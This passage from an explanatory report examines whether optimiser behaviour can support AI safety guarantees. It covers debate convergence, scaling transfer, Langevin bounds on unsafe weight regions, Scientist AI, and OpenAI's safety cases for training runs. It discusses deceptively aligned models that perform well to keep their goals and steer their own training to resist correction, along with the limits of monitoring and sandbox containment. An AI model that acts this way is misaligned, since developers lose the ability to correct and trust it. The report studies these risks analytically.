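With c = 10,000 and an average rise of 0.005, λ is 50. The estimate is less reliable in the middle of training, when the checkpoint usually isn't at a minimum. The sampler may then find lower losses nearby, which can make the estimate negative.

The coefficient can also stay the same when a model's predictions on new inputs change. In the model with two weights and one training example, every perfect fit has λ = ½. The weights could move from (2, 1) to (0, 5), changing the prediction for (1, −1) from 1 to −5, without changing the loss or λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* uses a refined coefficient, which researchers can calculate for one attention head or from the loss on other data. This could help developers who already know which data would reveal the change.

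So far, the coefficient has marked stages in how small transformers learn to predict text. AISI considers it an open question whether the coefficient can predict changes in honesty. The search for other internal signs has had mixed results. Rao and colleagues, for example, found no change that consistently marked the start of emergent misalignment.

A warning can also come too late for further training to correct the problem. Animals have critical periods, during which some abilities must develop or remain permanently impaired, and AISI says artificial networks seem to have similar ones. There is some evidence that early training sets inductive biases irreversibly, but no systematic study. Stochastic collapse may be one mechanism, because units that vanish early can't learn from later data. If a model's goals form during such a period, developers who discover a problem afterwards may have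 to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A guarantee would need a limit on how fast behaviour can change, and the choice of optimiser provides part of it. Sign descent moves each weight by exactly the learning rate, η, at each step, so if η is 0.00002, no weight can move more than 0.02 in 1,000 steps. Plain SGD has no such limit unless developers cap the gradient. The guarantee would still need a limit on how much behaviour can change when billions of weights each move a little. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this limit would have to be very loose, since about 25 steps of full fine-tuning on harmless examples removed most of Llama's refusals.

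### Whether small runs predict large ones

In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company said it would use smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution, but results from the small runs are evidence about the large run only if the biases seen in them also hold at the larger scale.

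Developers already carry some results from small models to large ones. In hyperparameter transfer, they tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model, then use a formula to adjust them for a larger one. For example, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each equal to 1, and sign descent raises every weight by 0.001. The output rises by 0.1 if n is 100 and by 10 if n is 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by 100 for the larger unit makes the two increases equal.

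Such a rule can make training equally fast and stable at both sizes without making the models generalise in the same way. Suppose a larger version of the two-weight model has ten weights for the first input, which it adds together, and still one for the second. Gradient descent moves each of the ten weights as fast as it moved the single one in the smaller model, so the first input gets a larger share of the credit. With the learning rates below, gradient descent halves the error at every step in both models, so their loss curves are identical.

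| Model | Learning rate for gradient descent | Gradient descent's prediction for (1, −1) | Sign descent's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for the first input | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten weights for the first input | 0.0122 | 2.32 | 2.14 |

The effect of switching optimisers doesn't transfer either, because the gap between the two predictions shrinks from 1 to 0.17. Real networks don't usually grow so unevenly, but if they did, the loss curve wouldn't show it.

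In some experiments, a small run would have misled a developer. Li, Gai and colleagues saw AdamW's advantage over Muon after fine-tuning appear with far fewer pretraining tokens per weight in their largest models than in their smallest. Drake and Eberstadt saw LoRA rank affect emergent misalignment only in their largest model.

To test whether findings transfer from small models to large ones, developers could train a series of models with one recipe, use the smaller ones to predict how the largest will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then check. Precise power laws relate loss to model size and computing power, although AISI notes that nobody can explain why they hold. AISI also asks whether simple scaling laws could forecast when signs of a concealed goal would appear. A long record of correct forecasts, over jumps in scale as large as the planned jump, would come closest to a guarantee.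 It would still be weak evidence about scheming, since a small model may behave well only because it isn't capable enough to scheme.

### Whether training reaches the solution in the proof

Scalable oversight means rewarding AI systems correctly even for work that people can't efficiently judge. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers hope that honesty is the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie. Some proofs about these methods describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. AISI points out that the safety guarantee then holds only if training converges sufficiently.

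This is harder than reaching a low loss on fixed data, because each debater's best strategy changes as the other learns. For example, in a game where one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses a number y to maximise it, the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take gradient steps at the same time with learning rate η, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, they spiral outwards and double their distance about every 139 steps.

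Suppose each player also pays a penalty of μ/2 times the square of their own number. The steps now converge if

η < 2μ/(1 + μ²)

With μ = 0.1, the limit on the learning rate is 0.198, so training reaches the equilibrium at a rate of 0.1 but not at 0.3. AISI asks for a similar result for debate, a critical learning rate that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

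A flat loss curve doesn't show that training has converged, since the weights may only be passing a saddle. Even a gradient of zero shows only that no tiny change helps, whereas an equilibrium in the proof's sense may have to withstand completely different strategies. A practical test is to freeze one debater and train new opponents against it. If any of them does much better than the original opponent, the pair wasn't at an equilibrium, though a better strategy may still exist even if none does.

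A useful guarantee would combine a limit on how much a system could gain by any change of strategy with a proof that the system would stay honest when gains of that size are available. Some errors would remain, since according to AISI, results on one version of debate guarantee honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001 and failures are independent, a system that makes 1,000 high-stakes decisions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A deceptive system could do more harm by concentrating its failures in the most important decisions.

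### Whether the model can steer its own updates

In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour helps determine its later training data, so it unavoidably has some influence on its own training, whether or not it intends to. If a model behaves in a certain way once in 10,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes will contain no example of that behaviour, in which case training on them can't directly reward or penalise it.

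The greater concern is a model that understands its training and considers how training will change it when choosing how to act. Hubinger's deceptively aligned model does this in a simple way, by performing well to keep its goal. A model that could influence its updates more precisely might preserve that goal even while developers tried to correct it. Evidence about the optimiser's biases would then be less useful, because it would describe only how training behaves when the model isn't trying to influence it.

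One reason to expect a model to steer its own training is that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if later training doesn't change it. More capable models also tend to understand training better. But each update averages over many episodes, so a model would have to act consistently across episodes that may share no memory. It may also lack the information about training needed to predict the effect of its actions. And if steering lowers the reward, training should weaken the tendency to steer. This last argument fails when the behaviour that preserves a goal also scores well, as in Hubinger's case, and the other two probably become weaker as models improve.

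Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Some researchers want to remove the incentive by design. *AI Safety* (2026) describes consequence-invariant training, part of a proposal called Scientist AI. The proposal's central component is a Predictor that forecasts the effects of actions but gains nothing in training by bringing those effects about. A forecaster that trains on tomorrow's news could raise its score by making its forecasts come true, while one that trains on a fixed archive could not. Developers can design such a predictor so that its training data doesn't depend on its outputs, but they can't do this for an agent that learns from the results of its own actions.

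### A bound on entering unsafe regions

Mathematicians can prove more about an idealised optimiser. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, a preprint from July, calculates how likely noisy gradient descent is to be in an unsafe region of weight space at any given time. The weights Q follow Langevin diffusion,

dQ = −∇J dt + σ dW

where J is the loss, σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random push that is equally strong in every direction. After long enough, the probability of finding the weights at Q is proportional to e^(−2J(Q)/σ²). Let p be the unsafe region's total probability in this final distribution. If the loss has a curvature of at least m, greater than zero, in every direction, then

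P(unsafe at time t) ≤ p + √(χp) e^(−mt)

where χ measures how far the starting distribution is from the final one. Suppose p is one in a million, χ is a million and m is 1. The bound is useless at the start, where it is just over 100%. It falls to 0.67% at time 5 and to two in a million at time 13.8.

An example with one weight shows that the waiting period is necessary. The loss is Q²/2, the weight starts at 10, and the unsafe region runs from 4 to 6. The final probability that the weight is in this region is only about 0.00003, but the weight has to cross the region on its way to zero. At time 0.69, there is a 75% chance that the weight is in the region. A model that takes actions during training could do harm then, even if the finished model would be safe. Oberman proves tighter bounds for regions that are isolated from the path of training, and for starting distributions that are already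 spread out like the final one.

The final probability p is small for two reasons. Unsafe weights are assumed to have a higher loss, and in a space with many dimensions they may occupy a tiny share of the volume. Oberman's main result is that p shrinks exponentially as the number of weights grows, but this depends on the shape of the unsafe region. For example, if the loss is half the sum of squared weights and σ² = 2, the probability that the first weight exceeds 3 is 0.13%, however many weights the model has. Oberman also warns that the constant in front of the exponential can grow with the number of weights.

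Several assumptions limit how well the theorem applies to real training. It assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which means there is only one minimum and the optimiser's bias can't favour one equally good solution over another. The line of solutions in the two-weight example violates this assumption. Oberman describes this setting as a model of late training or fine-tuning within one basin, and shows that the time-dependent bound also holds under a weaker condition. The theorem also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of SGD, and its use of continuous time removes the implicit penalties that come from finite steps. The theorem therefore leaves out much of the implicit bias that the safety debate is about.

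The hardest assumption to meet concerns the unsafe region. Oberman defines it with an alarm function, which assigns a number to every set of weights and counts the set as unsafe if the number exceeds a threshold. To write such a function for deception, developers would have to be able to tell from a model's weights whether it is deceptive, which they can't do. The theorem also requires weights with a high alarm value to have a high loss. A deceptive model with a low loss doesn't meet this requirement, and Oberman says explicitly that the argument doesn't cover such models.

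Oberman also claims that training of this kind rules out hidden objectives by construction, because the weights respond only to the loss. The training procedure has no hidden objective, but the resulting model could still have one, because a model with a goal of its own can have a low loss. So can a model that exploits a flaw in how the loss scores its answers.

The theorem supports a larger argument about Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). By Oberman's account, that argument limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to

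C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors among those with nearly the same loss, before training has favoured any of them. C_bad is the factor by which training increases that share. R_shell should be tiny if danger requires many coordinated errors. For example, if danger requires 50 independent errors, each with a probability of one half, R_shell is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A C_bad of 1,000 would still leave the risk at about one in a trillion, but a C_bad of 2⁵⁰ would remove all protection.

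This safety argument depends explicitly on inductive bias, since C_bad measures how strongly training prefers dangerous solutions to safe ones that fit about equally well. The argument assumes that C_bad is bounded and makes this a requirement on the training process. Oberman's examples show why the bound needs proof. In one with 1,000 weights, where the unsafe region lies at about 1.4 times the typical starting distance from the minimum, a closely related factor exceeds 10⁶⁶. The absolute probability of reaching the region is still low in that example because the region covers a small share of directions, but this depends on the loss being the same in every direction.

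### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training itself. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats a full safety case as a future goal.

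OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up training data, penalise attempts to exploit the scoring, track whether models recognise tests, and harden the sandboxes (closed environments) where models run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A second person must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

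Neither account includes any property of the optimiser among the safeguards, and neither does the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. None of them mentions update rules, flatness, convergence or a preference for one solution over another. The closest item in 卜's account is a requirement to investigate the causes of serious incidents through experiments on training dynamics, for instance by removing one component at a time. Such experiments could reveal an effect of the optimiser, but only after something has gone wrong.

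The guidelines still depend on some of the properties above. Monitoring helps only if dangerous behaviour becomes visible before it does serious harm, and the analysis of earlier runs in thezvi's outline helps only if those runs resemble the next one. OpenAI's main protection if these conditions fail is containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. If the containment holds, the argument for continuing a run doesn't require training to favour safe solutions. Releasing a model from the sandbox for wider use removes much of that protection.

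thezvi calls the full version of the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. Cotra has a more general objection to plans for auditing such arguments, which is that companies don't yet make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has since agreed to let a six-person team from the evaluation company Apollo Research work inside OpenAI for four months and assess some of its claims. One is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions. This claim is closer to inductive bias than anything in the published accounts of the guidelines, but it concerns what training rewards, not which of two equally rewarded models training produces.
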